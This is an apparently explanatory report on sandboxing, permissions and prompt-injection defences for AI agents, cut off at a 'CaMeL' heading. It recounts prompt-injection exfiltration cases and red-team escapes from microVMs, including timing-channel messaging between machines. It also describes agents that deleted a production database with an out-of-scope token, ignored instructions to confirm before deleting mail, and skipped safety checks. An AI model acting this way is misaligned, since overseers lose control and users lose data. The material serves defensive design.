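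A container gives a program its own view of the file system, the running processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* warns that a kernel vulnerability bypasses every control of this type and that the default settings are permissive. Red Hat (2026) describes a Linux kernel flaw disclosed that year, CVE-2026-31431, that let an unprivileged program corrupt file contents the kernel keeps in memory for all programs. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit.

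gVisor puts a second kernel in between. It is an ordinary program that carries out most Linux system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host that is reachable through that limited set. The detour slows each call down. Code that mostly calculates hardly notices, while code that opens thousands of small files does, and some programs need calls that gVisor does not offer. ChatGPT's tool for running code appears to use gVisor, since the blogger pncnmnp found its start-up message in the system log.

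A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware. Kata Containers, for instance, starts each container inside one. An attacker who compromises the guest's kernel controls only the guest and still has to get through the hypervisor to reach the host. However, each sandbox needs memory for its own kernel and time to boot.

| Barrier | What separates the code from the host | What an attacker needs to get out | Main cost |
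|---|---|---|---|
| Process with filtered system calls | A filter in the shared kernel | A flaw behind one of the permitted calls | Working out which calls the program needs |
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and networks | A flaw in the shared kernel, or a loose setting | Careful configuration |
| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A flaw in gVisor, and usually another in the host | Slower system calls, some incompatible programs |
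| Small virtual machine | A guest kernel on virtual hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or its virtual devices | Boot time, and memory for each kernel |

Learned components are harder to sandbox because inference usually needs a GPU. A container or gVisor sandbox with GPU access can reach the large driver in the host's kernel. A virtual machine can run the driver itself, but the host then relies on the IOMMU to stop the GPU from accessing memory outside the virtual machine. Code written by a model seldom needs a GPU, so designers can run it on a separate machine from the model.

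A strong kernel barrier also does not stop data from leaving through an open network connection. Red Hat argues that no single technology handles both kernel flaws and data theft. The deployment in Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) therefore nests two barriers. A program called OpenShell enforces rules about the agent's network use, and a Kata virtual machine surrounds both the agent and OpenShell.

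### Three products, three barriers

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) is the most detailed public account of such choices. It covers three products built on the company's Claude models. Anthropic argues that better models have made failures rarer, while wider access keeps increasing the damage a failure could do (roughly *f* and *D* in the formula for expected damage).

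| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical user | Anyone using the chat | A software developer | An office worker |
| Where the code runs | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer | The user's computer |
| Barrier | gVisor container that lasts for one session | Process sandbox supplied by the operating system | Virtual machine |
| What the code can reach | The files of that session | Can read files and write in the project folder; no network by default | The folders that the user shares with it |
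| Who judges exceptions | Nobody | The developer | Nobody |

On claude.ai, the code never runs on the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers isolated from one another. Hosting companies have long faced this problem, and Anthropic used an established solution.

Claude Code needs the developer's own files and tools to be of much use. Its first version asked permission before writing a file, running a command or using the network, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added the process sandbox, where Claude works mostly without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%. Claude Code can still ask permission to act outside the sandbox, because a developer can usually read a command and judge what it would do.

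Anthropic does not expect that of Cowork's users, so it gave Cowork a stricter boundary. In the original design, Claude ran entirely inside a virtual machine. No program outside the virtual machine could grant it an exception, so neither a persuasive email nor a tired user could create one.

Cowork also keeps the user's credentials, such as passwords and keys, out of the sandbox. They stay on the host in the keychain, the operating system's protected store, so code inside the virtual machine cannot leak them. The virtual machine receives only a session token with narrower rights, and revoking it leaves the user's own login intact. Code inside the machine can still misuse the token while the session lasts. Some other systems keep even the token out of the sandbox. The sandboxed program sends its request without a key, and a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) outside the sandbox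 adds the key. An attacker can then make requests through the proxy but cannot take the key and use it elsewhere.

Anthropic has since loosened the Cowork design. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, and Claude could not help the user find out why. The company therefore moved the agent loop, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools, to the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. That seems right for the code, but the loop also processes the model's output, and the virtual machine would no longer contain the effects of a bug in the loop.

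Anthropic also moved local connectors out of the virtual machine. These small programs link Claude to databases and other software on the same computer. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and broke when it was updated, and some had to run on the host anyway. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, so company administrators decide about each one.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings, which could start programs, before asking the user whether to trust the project. The sandbox was sound but took effect too late. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers this case because it also applies during start-up. Claude Code now processes the settings only after the user agrees to trust the project.

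Companies run security software that watches for suspicious programs on employees' computers, but it cannot inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, a drawback of isolation that Anthropic had not foreseen. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

### NVIDIA's minimum

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, approaches the same problem from the side of a company that uses coding agents. Its security testers consider three controls mandatory:

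- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writing outside the project folder.
- Block writing to the agent's configuration files wherever they are, even if the user approves.

The last rule exists because configuration files can name programs that start automatically, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit these files can use them to escape the sandbox the next time someone opens the project. Anthropic's three start-up flaws involved the same kind of file, but the attacker supplied it with the project.

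NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these rules. A check inside the agent's software can inspect the command that the model requests, but it can't control what a second program does if the command starts one. An operating-system sandbox, such as Claude Code's, covers every program that starts inside it.

The two companies differ more on reading files. Claude Code's sandbox permits reading outside the project folder, while NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking it. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel for the sandbox, which Cowork's virtual machine provides and Claude Code's process sandbox does not. Like Cowork's design, NVIDIA's advice is to supply secrets such as passwords only for the tasks that need them and to keep the rest out of the agent's environment.

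An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that NVIDIA's stricter position on reading has some merit. A member of the security team persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, nothing marked it as an attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by keeping the credentials out of reach or blocking the connection.

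### Egress control and its main weakness

Egress control limits where a program may send data over the network. The strictest version gives the sandbox no network access. More often, a proxy checks each destination against an allowlist and blocks connections to any that aren't on it. Designers also have to control the name lookups that precede most connections, because a lookup is itself a message to another computer and can carry data. NVIDIA therefore recommends restricting lookups to trusted servers.

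An allowlist limits which destinations sandboxed software can reach, but not what the software can do there. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was approved, so the files got out even though every barrier worked as designed.

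Anthropic concluded that approving a destination gives the program access to every function available there. Its new proxy inspects requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those carrying that virtual machine's session token, so an upload to a stranger's account fails. This works because Anthropic runs the service and knows what a legitimate request looks like. A company that lets its agents use a public code-hosting site or a file-sharing service would need a similar rule for each one, and many such services let anybody open an account.

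Network controls cannot solve the problem for the email assistant, because the mail server has to be on the allowlist and will deliver to anyone. A proxy can confirm that the assistant is talking to the right server, but whether a message should go to a particular person depends on what the assistant is allowed to do on that server.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked systems at Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In response, OpenAI stopped runs of its most advanced models in research clusters if those runs could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then decided case by case which runs could resume.

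*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) requires stronger sandboxes than before for code that a model writes and for software that a model's output could compromise. Such software processes what the model produces, whereas the picture decoder processes potentially hostile input before it reaches the model. OpenAI also removed vulnerable services that several workloads had shared and cut back permanent access rights, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of least common mechanism and least privilege. It arranged the networks so that taking over one workload or one supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet.

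Despite the changes, a model in training reached the web on September 20 through a misconfigured name server, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, and OpenAI suspended its main training for almost two weeks. Since training resumed, the models have had no live internet access and practise on stored web pages, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes as an "offline world". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three barriers around the models: a sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine around the sandbox, and a perimeter that separates the cluster from the internet.

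OpenAI also had its own strongest models attack these barriers, which produced the best recent evidence on how well such barriers hold. After July, OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for measurements, logs and logins. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found flaws in almost all of these services, and that these flaws gave them limited internet access. The services were again permitted ones, but this time the agents gained extra access through bugs rather than through a normal function such as uploading files.

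Some agents escaped from microVMs by combining several bugs. Others exchanged messages between supposedly separate machines by measuring how long a shared processor took to load data. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover this kind of timing channel. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the project behind Docker.

These findings qualify Anthropic's report in May that established barriers, such as gVisor and the hypervisors, had held in all its products, and that the flaws were in parts it had built itself, such as the allowlist proxy. Its advice to prefer established components is still sound, but those components had held against the attackers of the time, and OpenAI's agents spent hundreds of billions of tokens on the search. Few attackers could afford that in 2026, although the cost of a given level of skill is falling quickly. OpenAI no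 longer relies on sandboxing alone. It also monitors its models, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them.

### Grading a sandbox

The claim that a product runs agents "in a sandbox" tells a buyer very little, since the word can mean anything from an instruction to the agent to a virtual machine. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a community project from March 2026, tries to make such claims comparable. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar article by the head of Coder, a company that sells development environments, describes the taxonomy, which divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score based on how it is enforced.

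| Strength | How the limit works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | Full access to the network |
| 1 | The program has to cooperate | A proxy setting that the program can ignore |
| 2 | Other software enforces the limit, but an operator can change it | A filtering proxy that the program cannot avoid |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nothing can undo it while the program runs | A seccomp filter |
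| 4 | The resource does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

In *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, georgebuilds gives the layer a second score for how finely it can be adjusted: 0 for no control, 1 for an on/off switch, 2 for an allowlist and 3 for separate rules for each resource.

The taxonomy then applies fixed rules to the scores. It counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and credential layers each score at least 2. A virtual machine with an open internet connection and the user's keys inside might score 4 for files but 0 for the other two, so it would fail. A second product that filters traffic and keeps keys outside might score 0 for files, 2 for the network and 4 for credentials, and it would also fail. For a combination, the taxonomy takes the higher score in each layer, so the two products together would get 4, 2 and 4 and pass. This matches Red Hat's argument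 for using two sandboxes.

The difference between strengths 1 and 2 is probably the most useful part of the scale, because a limit that a program can ignore offers no protection once that program is hostile. The upper end is less convincing. The taxonomy gives microVMs a 4 because the host's resources do not exist inside them, but the hypervisor that keeps those resources out is software with bugs, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated. The strength score also measures only how hard it is to get around a limit, not whether the limit is in the right place. With its original allowlist, Cowork would probably have passed the rule on data theft because it had a virtual machine, a filtering proxy and credentials on the host, yet its users' files could still leave through an approved address.

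The scores also need checking. The project has graded 26 products, almost all from their documentation, although it supplies a test program that can probe a real sandbox. Coder's chief executive tried to grade OpenAI's environment from the July incident but mostly could not, because the public description left out too much. He also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for responses to a sandbox failure, such as shutting down the agent or replacing stolen keys, and that it gives credit for tamper-proof logs regardless of how soon anyone reads them.

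## Limiting what the component is allowed to do

Network controls cannot distinguish a harmful email from a useful one, because both reach the mail server by the same route and with the same login. The harm a faulty model can do through its normal interface depends on its permissions, which largely determine *D*, the damage term in the expected-damage formula.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in a system directory called SYSX, because it kept usage statistics there. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it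 had permission to write in SYSX.

Hardy could not find a good place to add a check. The compiler could not block all writes outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not block all writes to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added one. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write to SYSX. When it asked to open a file, it could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two.

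An email assistant that holds all of its owner's permissions is a deputy of this kind. It works for its owner, but it also reads text from anyone who knows the address. If a stranger emails an instruction to forward last month's mail and the model follows it, the mail server receives a request with the owner's valid login and carries it out, even though the stranger has no right to that mail.

The assistant is also harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's compiler used different parts of its code to write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. In a language model, the owner's request and the stranger's text share one context window, and the resulting tool call doesn't reliably show which of them prompted it.

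### Losses without an attacker

Excessive permissions can do damage even when nobody is trying to exploit them. On 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing routine work in a test environment at PocketOS, a supplier of car rental software. When a credential did not match, the agent searched unrelated files and found an access token created for managing web domains. It used the token to delete the company's production database.

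The hosting provider, Railway, confirmed the deletion. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token covered the customer's whole account. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project, but its set-up process did not make the difference obvious, and the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, and the delay would have made it easy to undo.

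The cause of an incident at Amazon is disputed. The Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, caused an interruption to a cloud service in December 2025. Amazon blames a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a user takes on) and states that the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays the newspaper's sources as saying that the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, without the usual approval of their output. Both accounts suggest that the permissions were too broad, though they disagree about whether to blame the AI. Amazon now requires a colleague's review for access to production systems.

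### Narrow tools and typed arguments

An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that ordinary code carries out. The simplest way to limit its authority is to give it fewer, narrower tools. A tool that runs any command lets the agent do anything the command line can. A "send email" tool that accepts any recipient, subject and body is narrower, but still lets the agent send anything to anyone. A "reply" tool that takes only a message number and a body is narrower again, because code looks up the recipient. It does not stop an attacker who wrote the original message, because the reply goes to the attacker.

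Restricting the type of each argument limits the component further. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler describes a model that reads a product description and suggests how many units to buy. An attacker may have written the description to include hidden instructions, but if backend code accepts only an integer from the model, the worst result is a wrong quantity. Brauchler says fixed code must define and check the type, because a second model doing the check could be manipulated by the same instructions.

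Suppose the email assistant has a tool for answering invitations that accepts only a message number and one of three proposed times. A hijacked model can choose the wrong time, but that choice carries at most about 1.6 bits of information (log₂ 3), far too little to leak the contents of a mailbox.

Tools can also become dangerous in combination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends testing them together as well as individually, because a tool that reads sensitive records and a tool that sends messages outside the company can together leak the records. The guide also warns that an update may add a write function to a read-only connector, and recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them.

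### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler one capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for the debugging output. Users can hand over only capabilities they hold, so a user without access to the billing file could not have directed output there, and the compiler would not have needed to check file names.

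Unix file descriptors are an everyday version of this, and UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* apply them to Hardy's compiler. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that identifies the open file. The compiler can then write to that file without having permission to open others. It can't gain access to more files by guessing other numbers, because the kernel keeps a table of the files each process has open.

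An email assistant needs a similar table, because a language model can output any thread number. When the owner clicks "summarise this thread", the program around the model can enter that thread in a table for the current task, and the reading tool can refuse every thread that isn't in the table. A hidden instruction to open last year's tax correspondence then fails even if the model tries to follow it. This works well when the owner selects a specific thread, but less well for requests like "find the plumber's invoice", because the assistant needs permission to search the mailbox.

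### A policy check before every action

A policy check is a program outside the model that examines each tool call and allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Instructions in the prompt can't replace this check because the model may not follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and it did not stop when she told it to.

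A few rules would cover much of what the email assistant does. The check could allow replies to people already in the thread, ask the owner about any new address, and refuse to send more than one attachment to a stranger. A system called Progent generates rules like these over tools and their arguments. Yan built a proxy for people who would never write such rules. A language model reads each tool's description and sorts the tool by consequence, such as spending, sending or deleting, and the user chooses "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If no rule matches or the model's classification is uncertain, the proxy asks the user.

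The proxy's main label matched that of human judges for 90% of 100 tools that Yan had not used to develop it, many of them deliberately ambiguous. Its full set of labels matched theirs for only 69%. The proxy also labels a tool based on its maker's description, which may be false, and does not use the arguments of a particular call.

A check is only useful if every route to the action passes through it. Microsoft found that an action it had blocked in one tool was still available through another channel that skipped the check. This violated Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. OpenAI therefore recommends placing each limit as close as possible to the action's effect so that, for example, the payment system itself enforces the payment limit however the request arrives.

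Even a well-placed rule can permit an action that isn't part of the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The rules allow both the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a new contract.

### Credentials the model never holds

A tool that contacts another service needs a credential, and the usual precaution against theft is to limit what the credential permits and how long it lasts. OpenAI describes a two-step version in which the system first issues a token for the task, tied to the agent and the person who requested the work. The system then exchanges the token for a credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. Revoking the credential does not stop work already under way, and stopping the task may leave a credential valid elsewhere.

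Anthropic concluded that narrow credentials were not enough for Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) explains that the first design put the agent's software, its credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, and could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower tokens would have limited this attack, but Anthropic objected that they rely on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and such assumptions become outdated as models improve.

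The new design keeps tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them. For code repositories, the system uses each repository's token to copy the files into the sandbox at the start and configures the connection so Claude can fetch and upload changes without handling the token. For other services, the tokens stay in a vault. Claude sends its request to a type of proxy called a credential broker, which identifies the session, fetches the matching credential and makes the call.

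Microsoft went further with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft's *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) describes an early test in which the agent's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. Nobody had attacked it. Microsoft moved the code the agent writes into a microVM and put a broker at the exit. Uploading a code change now works like this:

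1. The agent runs the ordinary upload command, which asks for a credential as it always has.
2. The command receives a handle, a piece of text that is worthless outside the broker, and attaches it to its request.
3. The broker checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress, that the request is going to the approved repository, and that it performs the approved operation.
4. The broker replaces the handle with a short-lived real credential and sends the request on. The handle never works again.

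The broker keeps the credential out of the microVM and the model's context window, so the agent cannot leak it. But the broker does not stop harmful requests that its rules allow. If hidden text causes the agent to push bad code to a permitted branch, the broker will supply the credential.

A model can also receive secrets in the ordinary data it reads. Azure SRE Agent once found a password in a customer's code, quoted it in its report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the output reaches the model, but it can remove only those it detects.

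Because a whole team shares the agent, it could also become a confused deputy, using its own permissions to do something for a colleague who lacks them. Microsoft therefore sets which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts work, based on the role of the person asking. According to Microsoft's documentation, an administrator can lend the agent their own permissions for one action when it lacks the necessary ones. The action fails if the administrator's permissions don't cover it either.

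### Read, draft, send

OpenAI's guide has a useful measure for comparing such designs, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before someone or something else must make another decision. The email assistant could have any of three levels of authority, each including the one before.

| Level | What the tools permit | What one bad decision can cause | What can still prevent harm |
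|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search and open mail, show a summary | A summary that leaves out a deadline or repeats a scam as news from the bank | The owner's doubts, or a look at the original |
| Draft | Save a reply in the drafts folder | A reply with a confidential price, the wrong recipient or an attacker's account number, ready to go | The owner's reading of the draft |
| Send | Send to any address | Years of mail in a stranger's hands, a scam sent to every contact, or a contract accepted in the owner's name | Nothing, once the message has left |

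The risk increases most when an assistant that can draft email is also allowed to send it. A mailbox receives login codes and password-reset links for other accounts, so an attacker who controls an assistant with permission to read and send may be able to take over those accounts too.

The lower levels are safe only if they give the model no indirect way to send data out. For example, if the program that displays a read-only assistant's summary loads pictures from the web, a hijacked model can write a picture address that contains text from the mailbox, and the program sends this text out when it requests the picture. Drafts saved in a shared folder can also expose private text to colleagues.

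The assistant could be allowed to send messages to people in the thread but only draft messages to anyone else. A limit of 20 recipients a day would stop a scam from reaching 2,000 contacts, but a size limit would also be needed to stop the assistant from attaching the whole archive to one message. Holding each message in the outbox for ten minutes would give the owner time to cancel it, a shorter version of Railway's 48-hour window.

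### Approval by a person

Many products leave the last decision to the user, which works badly when users have to decide often. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and default limits later cut the number of requests by 84%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that experienced users let Claude Code act without asking about twice as often as new users did. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which is a reasonable way to supervise slow work but would not have helped PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

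*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research on permission prompts that found the same fading attention Anthropic noticed with Claude Code. It also points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces, so a later code review won't necessarily catch a bad approval.

Approval requests can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 105 of them user review was part of the problem. In 80 of those, the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For instance, a request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

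Yan's experiment is the best direct test of the alternatives. In it, 113 participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, a second let a model decide, and a third set "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance.

Setting rules gave the weakest protection, with participants letting through 148 of the excessive actions, about 60%. The share was 20 percentage points lower with separate approval and 14.5 points lower with the model, so even the best arrangement let through roughly 40%. Under the rules, excessive actions went through mostly because people approved them, not because of the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person then approved 133 of the 148 actions. Perhaps they assumed that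 their rules had already caught the worst actions. The experiment can't confirm this, because the three designs differed in several ways, and people may be more careful with their own mail than with a simulation.

Software that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission could therefore allow actions the user doesn't want.

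Letting a model approve actions means users have fewer to approve by hand, but the model is another learned component that can make errors. Claude Code's automatic mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic regards it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox.

It still makes sense to ask a person to approve actions that are rare and can't be undone. A reviewer who gets few requests can give each one some attention, and permanent harm can't be corrected later. Microsoft keeps human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences, but argues that a person who has to approve every step is still operating the system "one click at a time". *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that makes a sensible choice about which actions need approval. By default, its agents can read freely and edit files in the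 user's project without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions.

The request should also describe the action's effect. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the resource and the destination, and Salerno and colleagues want tools to indicate whether an action can be reversed. A reviewer can refuse "Send 14 attachments to an address you have never written to; this cannot be undone" much more easily than "Allow send_email?".

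Azure SRE Agent can currently read freely, but it needs approval before any change and cannot delete. In one case, the agent shut down a virtual machine by a route that the approval policy did not cover. It was supposed to make five safety checks first, but the logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. Microsoft is now building a separate guard that rates each action by the operation, the target and the evidence for it, so that low-risk changes can go ahead and doubtful ones wait. Microsoft describes this guard as the least settled part of its design.

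### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test for deciding which agents may act without supervision. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as human approval.

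Meta's rule extends what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving an agent access to private data, untrusted content and external communication together, because an attacker can then steal the data. In his review of Meta's rule, he welcomed the addition of "changing state", which covers harm other than theft.

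Meta's own example is an email assistant, and there are three ways to make it comply:

- It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends.
- It has no access to real private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

The first option fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account or a friend forwards a stranger's text. The second makes the assistant useless to its owner. That leaves the third, which amounts to the draft level of authority with a few exceptions. It relies on a person reading the draft, and Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

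Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things "safe". Willison soon objected, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*, that this pair can do harm even without access to private data. For example, a hijacked agent could post abuse under a company's name. He conceded that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Memory is another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in an agent's stored memory comes back whenever the agent starts. An assistant could read a stranger's message on Monday in a session that cannot send mail, save a "reminder" from it, and act on the reminder on Tuesday in a session that reads only trusted mail. Both sessions would comply with the rule, so it works only if designers treat memory that untrusted text may have influenced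 as untrusted input.

The Rule of Two also covers only prompt injection, and Meta lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks it doesn't address. The PocketOS agent could access sensitive systems and change them, and Railway's account mentions no hostile text. The agent could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database, because its token was not limited to web domains.

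## Keeping untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions

Narrow permissions limit the harm a hijacked agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the actions its permissions allow. If the email assistant can reply to anyone in a thread, a hidden instruction in one message can trigger a reply the owner never requested. Several designs restrict the agent's choice of actions by controlling which part of the system reads untrusted text and what that part can cause afterwards, because their designers assume that prompt injection will sometimes succeed.

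### Why a model cannot separate instructions from data

Databases have a reliable way to keep commands and data apart. A program sends the command with a placeholder in it and supplies the data, such as a customer's name, separately. The database then treats that data as a name, even if somebody has typed a command there. Language models have no separate channel for data. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the owner's request and the text of emails or web pages end up in a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers can show where an email begins and ends, but they are part of the same stream, and only training makes the model treat them as boundaries.

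Training has made models much more resistant to injected instructions, but not immune. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test in which attackers made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, a hostile email sent to a thousand assistants would succeed about five times. Filters that search incoming text for injected instructions are no more reliable, since Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers who adapt to published defences can get past them.

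### Six patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns, each of which restricts what the agent can do.

| Pattern | What the model sees | What the model decides | What an attacker can still influence |
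|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The user's request, but never the result of an action | Which of a fixed list of actions to run | Nothing, unless hostile text gets into the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The request, then tool results once the plan is fixed | The list of tool calls, in advance | The content of the planned calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | One document for each isolated copy of the model | A restricted answer about that document, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
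| Dual model | Request and variable names for one model, untrusted text for the other | Tool calls for the first model, the content of variables for the second | The content of the variables |
| Code then execute | The request and descriptions of the tools | A complete program | The values that the program handles, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimisation | The request at first, and later only the data it led to | A query, then the wording of the answer | The query, but not the wording of the answer |

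The action selector suits a shop's chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The model only matches a request to an action, so hostile text in the shop's data never reaches it. But developers have to write every action in advance, which gives up most of a language model's flexibility.

Plan then execute is less strict. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to its owner's boss commits to two calls, one that reads today's calendar and one that emails the boss. A hostile calendar entry can change the text of that email but cannot add a recipient or a third call. The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits only to using a search command and a move command. Injected text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network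 drive.

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate, isolated copy of the model examines each file and answers a narrow question, such as whether the file is an invoice. Ordinary code can then collect the files that received a "yes". An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice. The malicious file does not affect the answers about other files.

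Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable, and the privileged model handles only the variable's name. When a tool call runs, an ordinary program replaces the name with the answer. The code-then-execute pattern extends this design by having the privileged model write a whole program before any data arrives.

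Context minimisation also protects against malicious instructions in the user's own request. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to make it offer a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query, deletes the customer's words from the context window, and then has the model write a reply from the query's results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also examine an email and calendar assistant. They expect the plan, code and dual-model patterns to reduce its usefulness only slightly, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. But an attacker can still influence the content of those actions. If the owner asks for a reply to an attacker's message, hidden text in that message could make the assistant include confidential material in the reply, which it then sends to the attacker as planned.

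### CaMeL, step by step

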